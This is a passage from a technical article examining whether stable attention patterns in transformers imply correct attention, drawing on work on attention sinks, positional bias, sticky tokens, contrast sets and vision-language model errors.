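so $t$ stays on top. The lead has to be twice $\varepsilon$ because the leader's score can fall while a rival's rises. If "lives", "Paris" and "Bangkok" have scores of 0, 1 and 3, "Bangkok" stays on top as long as no score moves by 1 or more. If we switch the scores of the two cities, "Paris" stays on top under the same condition. Nothing in the proof depends on which token is right.

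Zhang and colleagues use a more precise version because scores often move together. For example, if every score rises by 5, the attention pattern doesn't change. They calculate an upper limit on each rival's score minus the leader's, over all the inputs they allow. If that limit is negative for every rival, the leader can't change. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) also proves that the highest-scoring tokens stay the same, by breaking the new lead into the old lead and three terms, which come from the change in the vector that is attending, the changes in the vectors receiving attention, and the two kinds of change combined. It needs another proof, which bounds the change in the attention output, to show that the model's classification doesn't change.

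A token can keep the highest score and still lose most of its attention weight. If one token leads 999 others by 5 points each, its weight is only 0.13, because the small weights of the others add up. If its score then falls by 1 and all the others rise by 1, it still leads by 3, but its weight drops to 0.02. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) accounts for this in a proof that an attention sink keeps its weight when scores shift, by comparing the sink's score with the logarithm of the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated scores. A proof based only on the lead over the runner-up would need an extra margin of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of other tokens, which is 6.9 points for 999 tokens. The sink is often just the first token, so the proof guarantees that attention will stay on a token that may have nothing to do with the answer.

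A similar gap appears in recent work on padding, which means adding dummy tokens to bring texts to the same length. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, calculate how much $m$ visible padding tokens can change a head's output. If no value vector is longer than $C$, and some real token outscores every padding token by $\Delta$, the output changes by at most

$$2\,C\,m\,e^{-\Delta}$$

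With $C = 1$ and 100 padding tokens, a gap of 10 limits the change to 0.009. With a gap of 4, the formula gives 3.7, which is useless because the output can't change by more than 2 anyway. If the model masks the padding completely, the change is exactly zero. The real token in this result can be any token that isn't padding. If "Paris" outscores the padding by 10 points, the padding will hardly affect the head's output, even if the head should have attended to "Bangkok".

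### Near ties

The top token can switch when its lead is small compared with the disturbance. In the circuit collapse that Menary and colleagues describe, noise raises another token's score relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them. Lengthening or shortening the query vector alone can't cause this, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number and so preserves their order. For the top token to switch, the keys have to change by different amounts.

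In the earlier example, "Bangkok" scored 100 and "Paris" 95, and lengthening the "Paris" key by 10% gave "Paris" the higher score. The scores are equal when the key is about 5.3% longer, since 100 / 95 ≈ 1.053. The attention weight on "Bangkok" is 0.96 when the key is 2% longer, 0.56 at 5%, and 0.07 at 8%. A researcher who tested only increases of up to 2% would conclude that the head is very stable.

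Menary and colleagues' main addition model reached a 1% rate of collapse at a noise level of 11%, and two variants reached it at 7.5% and 5.5%. These figures count any change of top token as a collapse, so a collapse might move a head from the wrong token to the right one.

### What does follow

Stability does tell us something about accuracy if we already know that attention is right on one input. Suppose that:

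- the top token is the right one on the original input,
- the edit leaves the same token right, and
- the top token stays the same after the edit.

If a head's top token is right on the original input, and neither the top token nor the right token changes after an edit, then the top token is also right on the edited input. This can save work, because an annotator who marks "Bangkok" as right once doesn't have to mark it again for each paraphrase in which it is still the right token. By the same reasoning, if the head is on "Paris" in the original and stays there, it is wrong on all of those paraphrases.

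The combined attention weight on any group of tokens can't change by more than the total variation distance between the attention patterns on the original and edited inputs. So if the evidence tokens have a combined weight of 0.84 on the original input and the distance is 0.10, they have at least 0.74 on the edited input.

Stability guarantees errors when an edit moves the evidence to a different token, for example by swapping the two names. A head that attends to the same token before and after the edit must be wrong at least one of those times, so it is wrong on at least half of these inputs.

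For meaning-preserving edits, instability sets a minimum error rate. Take 100 pairs of inputs, each an original and an edited version with the same single right token. If the top token differs within a pair, at least one of the two must be wrong. If this happens in 20 pairs, there are at least 20 errors among 200 patterns, so the error rate is at least 10%. In general, if the top token differs in a share $d$ of the pairs,

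$$\text{error rate} \ \ge\ \frac{d}{2}$$

Instability can prove that attention is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't set an upper limit below 100% on the error rate. All 200 patterns could be wrong if the head moves from one wrong token to another in the 20 unstable pairs and stays on a wrong token in the rest. Stability can't prove that attention is ever right, because the error rate can be anything from 0% to 100% even when $d = 0$.

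More versions of each input give a stronger bound. If a head's top token is "Bangkok" in three paraphrases and "Paris" in two, at most three of the five patterns can be right, so at least 40% are wrong. To calculate this, the researcher needs to know that all the paraphrases have the same single right token, but not which token it is.

### Is there a single right token?

Often there is no single right token. In the passage "Bob lives in Bangkok. He has lived in Bangkok for years", a head could correctly attend to either mention of the city. If it moved from one to the other after an edit, it would count as unstable without making an error, and the $d/2$ bound would no longer hold. Treating the two mentions as one item fixes this case. It is harder when the equally good tokens are different words, because someone has to decide which ones count.

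The evidence can also be spread over several heads. One head might attend to "Bob" and another to "Bangkok", so neither attends to all of the evidence. Or two heads might do the same job, so an error in one doesn't affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues' model lost no accuracy on unaltered inputs when they removed either of the two heads, so an error in one of them on those inputs may not have affected the answer.

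Which token is right also depends on the head's function. Menary and colleagues describe a well-known two-step mechanism, the induction circuit, which continues a phrase that has appeared earlier in the text. For example, "Harry Potter" appears once and the text later reaches "Harry" again. In the first step, a head at "Potter" attends to the previous token and records at "Potter" that "Harry" came before it. In the second, a head at the new "Harry" uses that record to attend to "Potter" and copies it as the next word. The previous token is always the right one for the first head, so the circuit requires completely rigid attention in that step.

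The example also shows information moving between positions. By the second step, the vector at "Potter" also contains information about "Harry". Menary and colleagues suggest thinking of these vectors as memory buffers rather than tokens. In the passage about Bob, an early layer could copy the name of his city to the full stop at the end of the sentence. A later head that attended only to the full stop would then get the right information, but a measure that counts only the weight on "Bangkok" would give that head a score of zero. The same measure would give a high score to a head that attended to the position of "Bangkok" but picked up something else that earlier layers had stored there.

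A researcher could look for the information by applying activation patching to the vector at one position. This can show which positions the model relied on, but not which ones it should have relied on. If the model answers "Paris" because it looked up the wrong person, the test will identify the position of "Paris" as important. Using that result as the standard for accuracy would again compare the model with itself. To avoid this, a researcher could test only questions the model answers correctly, which requires an answer key, or use an annotator's marks on the original text and accept that they will miss information that has moved to other positions.

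## What does stable but wrong attention look like?

Stable but wrong attention usually stays fixed on a position, such as the first token or the end of a long prompt, or on a particular word wherever it appears. Synonym swaps rarely affect that position or word, so the attention pattern doesn't change. The problem shows only when an edit moves the evidence and the head's attention doesn't follow. Some heads that behave this way aren't making an error, because they contribute almost nothing to the model's output or serve a function for which no single token is the right one.

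### Attention sinks

The most common example is the attention sink on the first token, which in many models is a special marker at the start of every text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that put more than 0.8 of their attention weight on the first token on average. The share of such heads was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. A stability score averaged over all the heads of the largest model would therefore mostly measure how steady the sinks are.

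The sink comes from the structure of the model, so changing the words hardly affects it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how it forms. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later position receives a weighted average of several value vectors. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. In a simplified model, each value vector has length 1 and shares a component of length $\alpha$ with the others, and the expected squared length of the attention output $o$ is

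$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the squared weights sum to 1, so the output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over 64 tokens, the length is about 0.51. Peng and colleagues measured a similar decline in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. The feed-forward networks then amplify the difference. After two layers, the first position holds a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, so heads in later layers can find it on any input.

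Removing the start marker made almost no difference in this model from the third layer onwards. About 95% of heads there still gave more than 0.3 of their attention weight to whichever token came first. In Mistral-7B, the share of such heads across all layers fell from 87% to 2%, so Mistral-7B depends on the marker itself.

Sinks also make the rest of the model more stable. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, which weakens the sink. A change in one word reaches other positions through attention, and each layer multiplies it by an attention weight. Ignoring the rest of each layer, a path through three layers with weights of 0.5 passes on 0.5³, or about 0.125, of the change. If a sink reduces each weight to 0.05, the path passes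 on 0.05³, or about 0.0001.

The comparison is imperfect because a model can depend on its start marker for other reasons. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, and removing it raised the models' prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from running the model without a token it was trained with. Even so, a model with strong sinks can be stable under a synonym swap partly because so little of its attention goes to the words.

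### Is a sink an error?

A sink may be a harmless way for a head to do nothing. The softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight on some token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is too. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

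More evidence comes from changing the softmax so that heads don't need a sink. One variant adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If ten tokens all have scores of −5, their weights now sum to 0.06 instead of 1, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this change reduced first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports less success with a related idea, adding a learnable sink to each head. The added sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained a strong sink in others.

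Attention weights alone don't show whether a sink does nothing. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the value vector of a sink that does. If a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight, its output is never longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

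With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V = 1$, the limit is 0.17. If the sink's value vector is longer than that, the head adds more than a negligible amount.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images as a sequence of patches. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these vectors to zero hardly affected the model's final representation of the image. Others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Setting those to zero changed the representation substantially, but replacing them with the corresponding vector from a different image changed it much less. So even the sinks that affect the representation seem to add much the same thing for every image, and a stable sink of either kind is weak evidence that the model found the relevant part of the picture.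 These tests don't cover language models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether a sink in a language model is an empty position or a place to store information for later.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how many attention heads in language models do nothing. For each input, they set the outputs of apparently inactive heads to zero. Across 14 models, they could do this to more than 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, within 1% of the original. Measuring the size of a head's output was generally the best way to find inactive heads. Relying on first-token attention would have missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads.

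That 12% is far below the 46% of heads with strong sinks in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 14 models. The two figures come from different inputs and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many heads with sinks still do something useful with their remaining weight. If a head's output is negligible on a given input, its stable attention is uninformative rather than wrong. Otherwise, whether its attention is wrong depends on where the remaining weight goes.

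A sink can become useful without any change in the attention pattern. The start marker normally contains no information about the text, because it can't attend to anything after it. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) let it attend to the whole prompt in one layer, so that it held a rough summary that later tokens could use. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks of questions about images slightly, from 77.3% to 78.6%. It also shifted some attention from the marker to the content of the prompt, so the strength of the sink depends partly on the marker being empty.

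### Heads that spread their attention by position

Some heads attend broadly to the surrounding text and pay little regard to which words are in it. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads like this in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 and found that a simple formula approximates their attention:

$$a_i \approx \frac{\pi_i\, c_i}{\sum_j \pi_j\, c_j}$$

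Here $\pi_i$ is the positional kernel, the weight that position $i$ would get if every token were the same, and $c_i$ adjusts for the actual token. For the six heads Gibson analysed, the total variation distance between this approximation and the real pattern was typically about 0.05.

Suppose such a head has a kernel that is uniform over 100 tokens, and $c_i$ is 2 for "Bangkok" and 1 for everything else. "Bangkok" gets a weight of about 0.02. If we replace it with a word whose $c_i$ is 1, the attention pattern changes by a total variation distance of only 0.01, even though the evidence is gone.

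This is a good way to identify the kind of text the model is processing, though it would work poorly for finding Bob's city. Together, the six heads produce a rough summary of the surrounding words. Gibson identified a neuron that uses this summary to distinguish Commonwealth from American English, with words such as "colour" and "NHS" pushing it one way and "color" and "Texas" the other. Each word is only slight evidence, so it makes sense to attend to many of them. The attention is wrong only if the model relies on these heads for a question that depends on one particular word.

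### The start and end of a long context

Language models often answer less accurately when the evidence is in the middle of a long prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) describes earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues, who found that attention is also higher at the start and end of the prompt, regardless of relevance. Subtracting the part of the attention that depended only on position helped models use the middle. The paper also describes work that attributes the higher attention at the start to the mask, and at the end to residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input.

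The effect persists in recent models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems surrounded by filler text. With the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 22% and Kimi k2.5 solved 40%. Putting the problem in the middle twice raised these figures to 70% and 92%, but a Qwen model stayed at 4%. When the second copy was at the end instead, all nine models came within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. So the models could solve the problems, and the middle position lowered their accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, an extra copy at the end fully restored accuracy for only two of the four models tested.

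These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that attention was responsible. *LongCrafter* (2026) measured both attention and retrieval accuracy while moving the document with the answer among 20 candidates. For models trained on existing datasets, accuracy fell as the document moved later, to about 71% for one Llama model and 40% for one Qwen model. These models also gave the evidence less attention than models trained on the new LongCrafter dataset, whose accuracy was nearly perfect at every position. The attention figures average over all heads and layers, and the training could have improved attention and accuracy separately, so the results suggest but don't prove that attention was responsible.

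The preferred position isn't the same in every model or task:

- *General Decision Models* (2026) found the lowest accuracy near the middle for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model restricted to a fixed set of outputs.
- In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), most models did best with the evidence at either end when answering from several documents, but the first position had a clear advantage in multiple-choice tasks.
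- In *Lost at the End* (2026), a model answering questions about images with the help of ten text passages was right 45.2% of the time when the relevant passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it was last.
- Exploratory results in *Mixing Matters* (2026) suggest that changing the layout of a prompt can alter the effect of position as much as switching to another family of models.

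*Lost at the End* also found that the model took its answer from one of the other passages 20.8% of the time when the relevant passage came first and 41.8% when it came last. We would expect this kind of error if attention stays near the top of the list when the evidence moves down, although the model could also make it for other reasons. Position may matter less in practice, because real search results also put misleading passages in the favoured positions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work that found position had only a marginal effect in such settings.

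Some researchers argue that the bias toward the ends may be a reasonable adaptation to the demands of training. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small language models from scratch on two memory tasks. The task that required recalling everything in a list equally well led to better recall of the start, while the task that rewarded recalling the most recent items led to better recall of the end. Together, the two tasks reproduced the pattern seen in large models. But attending to the ends is still an error when the answer to a question is in the middle.

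### Sticky tokens

Attention can also get stuck on punctuation or on words such as "and" and "of", forming sinks. Peng and colleagues regard these sinks as generally harmful, unlike the one on the first token, and cite work in which suppressing them improved performance.

A more extreme example comes from embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare texts by the angle between their vectors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, studied "sticky tokens", which make a text's similarity to other texts nearly the same whatever the text means. One such token in the embedding model Sentence-T5-base is "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work". Adding it repeatedly to one of two sentences pulls their similarity towards about 0.8, the average similarity between the model's token vectors. A score of 0.7 rises and a score of 0.9 falls,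 so the score no longer indicates which pair is closer in meaning. Adding "and" has much less effect.

Formally, let $u$ be the average similarity between token vectors, and let $I(s_2,t,n)$ be the sentence $s_2$ with $n$ copies of the token $t$ inserted. The token is sticky if, for any two sentences and whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random places,

$$\left|\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(s_1,\, I(s_2,t,n)\big) - u\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

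Checking every token against every pair of sentences would be slow, so Chen and colleagues first scored each token on a sample of pairs with below-average similarity, then tested the top 2% more thoroughly. In Sentence-T5-base, this narrowed a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens to 642 candidates, of which 21 were sticky. Across 40 models, they found 868 sticky tokens, many of them special markers, unused entries or word fragments.

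They analyzed attention in each layer and concluded that sticky tokens overshadow the rest of the input. A head that gives most of its weight to copies of "lucrarea" should have a very stable pattern, because changing the other words affects only the small remaining share. This pattern is more clearly an error than a sink on the first token, because the inserted token has a large effect on the output. Adding sticky tokens reduced retrieval accuracy on NFCorpus, a benchmark of medical searches, by more than 50% for some models. Ordinary users are unlikely to type "lucrarea" several times, but someone could do it deliberately to manipulate search results.

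### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Suppose every training passage about two people asks about the second one. A head that always attends to the second city would be right every time. Neither synonym swaps nor a test set with the same pattern would reveal that it ignores the names.

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) created a shortcut much like this by fine-tuning search models on data in which the relevant text was mostly in one part of each passage. The models performed best when the relevant text was near the position emphasised in training. Performance varied much less with position when the training data covered all positions evenly. The same architecture could learn to favour different positions, so the bias came at least partly from the data. The experiment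 measured search performance rather than attention, but an attention head could learn the same kind of rule.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the inputs. In the invented example, always attending to the second city works for the training passages but fails when someone asks about the first person.

### Attention that should have moved

Most research on robustness looks for models that change their output when they shouldn't. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) studied the opposite problem and showed that what an image depicts can be changed without changing an image classifier's internal response to it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) found that reducing one problem can worsen the other. Small changes to images altered the correct label according to people,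 but models built to resist small changes kept their original predictions.

The same conflict arises with text. Swapping two names changes only two words but also changes where the evidence is, while a paraphrase can change ten words and keep the same meaning.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl and colleagues (2020) changed the meaning of questions, for example by replacing a name, and searched for versions where the model should have changed its answer but gave the original one with even more confidence. They found such questions for models trained on two reading benchmarks, even though the training data included questions that the passage couldn't answer. These models are much older than the ones in use today, and the experiments examined the models' answers rather than their attention.

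Attention sometimes changes when the meaning does. In *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023) replaced one word in each of about 20,000 sentences with a word to which the model gave a low probability in that position. In the last layer of RoBERTa base, a model related to BERT, the average attention that the position gave to itself fell from 0.124 to 0.043. The direction of the change varies by layer, though. In BERT, this attention fell in the first two layers and the last three but rose in the seven between them. These results show that the attention pattern reacts to a surprising word, but not whether it moves to the word that matters.

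To test that, a researcher needs edits with a known correct result. *CheckList* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020), a method for testing language models, includes edits that should leave the prediction the same and edits that should change it in a specified direction. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, which experts create by making small changes to existing test questions, usually so that the correct answer changes. Models often do noticeably worse on the changed questions. Both methods test predictions, but the same edits can test attention if a researcher marks the evidence tokens in each version.

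### A pair of edits

For the earlier question of where Bob lives, a head might give 0.84 of its weight to "Bangkok" and 0.11 to "Paris". If replacing "lives" with "resides" moves only 0.01 of the weight, the head passes the stability test.

The second edit swaps the names:

> Bob lives in Paris. Alice lives in Bangkok. Which city does Bob live in?

The evidence is now "Paris". A head that finds Bob's city should put about 0.84 of its attention on "Paris" and 0.11 on "Bangkok", a total variation distance of 0.73 from the original. A head that still puts 0.84 on "Bangkok" has a distance of zero, which is a perfect stability score, but it fails this part of the test.

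The researcher has to check that the weight went to "Paris", because the head could make a large movement and still fail by moving from "Bangkok" to "Alice".

Reversing the order of the sentences also helps show whether the head is responding to a position or a word. Bob still lives in Bangkok, but "Bangkok" now comes before "Paris". A head that always attends to the second city will switch to "Paris", while one that responds to the word "Bangkok" will still attend to it.

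| What the head attends to | "lives" → "resides" | Names swapped | Sentences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's city | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Always the second city | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always "Bangkok" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Always the first token | Stable, but misses the evidence | Fail | Fail |

If a head always attends to the first token, we also need to check whether its output is negligible, because if it is, the head's failures don't affect the answer. The same goes for any other head that does nothing on these inputs.

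A head's score also depends on how researchers combine the results of the two edits. In passages like this one, a head that always attends to the second city passes every synonym swap and fails every name swap, so it averages 50%. It scores 0% if researchers count only the passages where it passes both. A head that passes 95 of 100 synonym swaps and 40 of 100 name swaps averages 67.5%, but it passes both on at most 40 of the 100 passages.

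## If a model attends to the right tokens, is its answer right?

The answer can still be wrong, because the tokens' value vectors may contain the wrong information and other parts of the model can outweigh the attention head's output. In experiments on images and text, models often answer wrongly even when they have found the relevant region or passage.

### When the weights stay fixed and the values change

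A head's output is $o = \sum_i p_i v_i$. Suppose an edit changes the weights from $p_i$ to $p'_i$ and the value vectors from $v_i$ to $v'_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i p_i v'_i$ splits the change in the output exactly into two sums:

$$o' - o = \sum_i p_i\,(v'_i - v_i) + \sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\,v'_i$$

The first sum is the effect of the new values, and the second is the effect of the new weights. If the attention pattern is perfectly stable, the second sum is zero, but the first can be any size.

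Suppose each value is a single number, and a positive output favours "Bangkok" while a negative one favours "Paris". With weights of (0.9, 0.1) and values of (1, −1), the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an edit lowers the first value to −0.2 without changing the weights, the output becomes −0.18 − 0.1 = −0.28, and the head favours the wrong city. The whole change of −1.08 comes from the first sum, and every stability measure based on the weights gives a perfect score.

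This can happen because a head computes keys and values from the same vector with different matrices. Suppose the vector at a position is (3, 1), the key depends only on the first entry, and the value depends only on the second. If an earlier layer changes the vector to (3, −0.2), the head attends to the position exactly as before but gets a different value from it. Something similar may explain why the synonym swap in the earlier film review flipped the prediction but hardly changed the attention.

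Attention weights can also change without changing the output. If every token has the same value $v$, the second sum is $v \sum_i (p'_i - p_i)$, which is zero because both patterns sum to one. The weights could then go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a total variation distance of 0.8, with no effect on the output.

The length of the second sum is at most the total variation distance times the largest distance between any two of the new value vectors. For example, if 0.10 of the weight moves and the values are 1 and −1, the change in weights changes the output by at most 0.2. A stability score therefore limits only the part of the change in a head's output that comes from the weights, and calculating that limit also requires knowing how far apart the value vectors are.

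When weights and values both change, the share of the output change attributed to each depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the values change as in the example and the weights also go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). The output falls by 1.4. The formula above attributes 1.08 of this to the values and 0.32 to the weights. An equally exact version, which changes the weights first, attributes 0.6 to the values and 0.8 to the weights. A researcher who reports how much of a change attention caused should give both versions.

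### The rest of the model

A head's output is also only one contribution to the answer. It joins the outputs of the other heads and the feed-forward networks (MLP layers) in a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Suppose one head attends to "Bangkok" and raises that city's final score by 2 points, while the other heads and the feed-forward networks together raise the score of "Paris" by 3. "Paris" then leads by 1 point, and if these are the only two candidates, the softmax gives it a probability of 0.73. In a real model the contributions don't simply add up, because later layers also transform what earlier layers added.

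A strong association from training can affect the answer in this way even if no head attends to the wrong token. If a head finds the right city only in one of the last layers, too few layers may remain to use it, for example to name the country.

### Attention to the evidence in images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, provide some of the clearest evidence because people can mark the relevant part of an image. Each image patch is a token, so a box around that part identifies the relevant tokens. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues used VisualCOT, a dataset that includes such boxes, and averaged attention over the heads in each layer.

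In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 attended little to the image, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the boxes. Across several model families, the deeper layers attended more strongly to the evidence even when the answer was wrong.

Liu and colleagues illustrate three kinds of error. A model may refuse to answer even though the evidence is in the image, give only part of the answer, or describe something that isn't there. In an example of the last kind, a model connected the word "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training text.

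These results compare evidence patches with other patches, so they don't show that the evidence received a large share of the total attention. Image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens in every layer. The average for wrong answers could also include questions where the model missed the evidence completely.

The choice of layers matters too. When attention was averaged over all layers, the AUROC for ranking evidence patches above others ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 across six models. Liu and colleagues' method, which uses only the best tenth of layers, raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.85. Finding those layers took about 100 labelled examples. Even then, an irrelevant patch outranked a relevant one in at least 15% of comparisons.

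They next tried to make models use what their attention had found, by darkening the rest of the image. Their method averages the attention of the best layers, removes isolated patches with implausibly high values and smooths the result, giving each pixel an evidence score $\tilde e$. It then multiplies the pixel's brightness by

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde e$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a pixel with a score of 1 stays the same and one with a score of 0 becomes half as bright. The model then answers the question again from the new image, without further training. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over four sets of questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs.

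| Model | Original image | Darkened image | Attention taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Itself |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL |

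All eight models improved, by 5.67 percentage points on average. Simply telling the models to look at the evidence changed their scores by less than 1 point in either direction.

Qwen2.5-VL chose the regions for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models (last column) because Liu and colleagues ran into memory problems when extracting those models' own attention. LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 11.1 points, the largest, therefore doesn't show that it had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained about 5.5 points on average, which better supports the idea that they had located evidence they weren't using.

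Darkening the image changes the model's input, which changes both the attention weights and the values. The improvement could come from using the evidence better, attending to it more strongly, or removing distractions. Most of the errors remained. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's error rate, for example, fell from 26.6% to 21.6%.

### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

Errors can also come from a model's bias toward a particular answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has, and people checked the pictures by hand.

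Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the usual version. Accuracy on questions about animal legs was 2.12%. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image made little difference. The newer GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly, though today's models may do better.

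Vo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn an image into vectors for the language model. The probe reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting. The vectors therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, so the errors probably arose later. But the probe shows only that a classifier can extract this information, not that the language model attended to it. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so the encoders were presumably not those of the five commercial models.

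Removing the background from the altered pictures raised average accuracy to 38.14% and reduced the share of expected answers to 35.12%. The background, which didn't contain the answer, had therefore pushed the models towards the usual number. Vo and colleagues didn't report where the models attended in these tests. The accuracy figures are consistent with a model that attends to the fifth leg and still answers "four" from memory, and with one that recognises a dog and hardly attends to the legs.

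### Recognising something without knowing the answer

Some questions about images require facts that aren't in the image, so attending to the right part of it isn't enough to answer them. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. One model said that a moth in a photograph was native to the East Coast of North America. When asked whether it was a pale tussock moth, the model correctly said yes, but that species is native to Europe and Asia.

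One set of questions covered well-known people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the other covered plants and animals. To pass a recognition test, the model had to confirm the correct name and reject three wrong ones. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, it got the question again with the name included. The fact counted as "unrecallable" if the model now answered correctly, and "unknown" if it was still wrong.

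| Outcome, as a share of questions in four models | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognises it, and needs the name to recall the fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognises it, but fails even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

In all four models, at least half of the questions about plants and animals led to an error that persisted even when the model recognised the subject and had its name. This is partly because the researchers had excluded any question that one of the models could answer from a blank image, which removed many easy ones.

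In the middle row, the model knows the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture alone. Of the rows, this is the closest to a case where the model has the right evidence and fails to use it. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the model recognises the subject too late in its layers to retrieve what it knows. If so, its attention to the image could be entirely correct and its answer still wrong.

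They warn that these categories describe test results and don't prove what caused each error. The recognition test supplies the name, so a model could pass it by recognizing only roughly what the picture shows. For example, it might recognize the insect only as a moth and rank "pale tussock moth" above the three alternatives.

### Reciting the evidence and still failing

Text-only models can also fail when they have the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split ordinary problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question. They put the evidence first, then thousands of tokens from unrelated essays, then the question.

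In a separate run, the model had to recite both the evidence and the question, which tested whether it could still find the evidence. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. With MMLU exam problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, about the same as with short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

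In a much simpler task, Llama was given 50 variables and had to add three of them. It solved 96% of these problems without the essays. Adding the essays reduced its accuracy by 59%, but its recitation score by only 8%.

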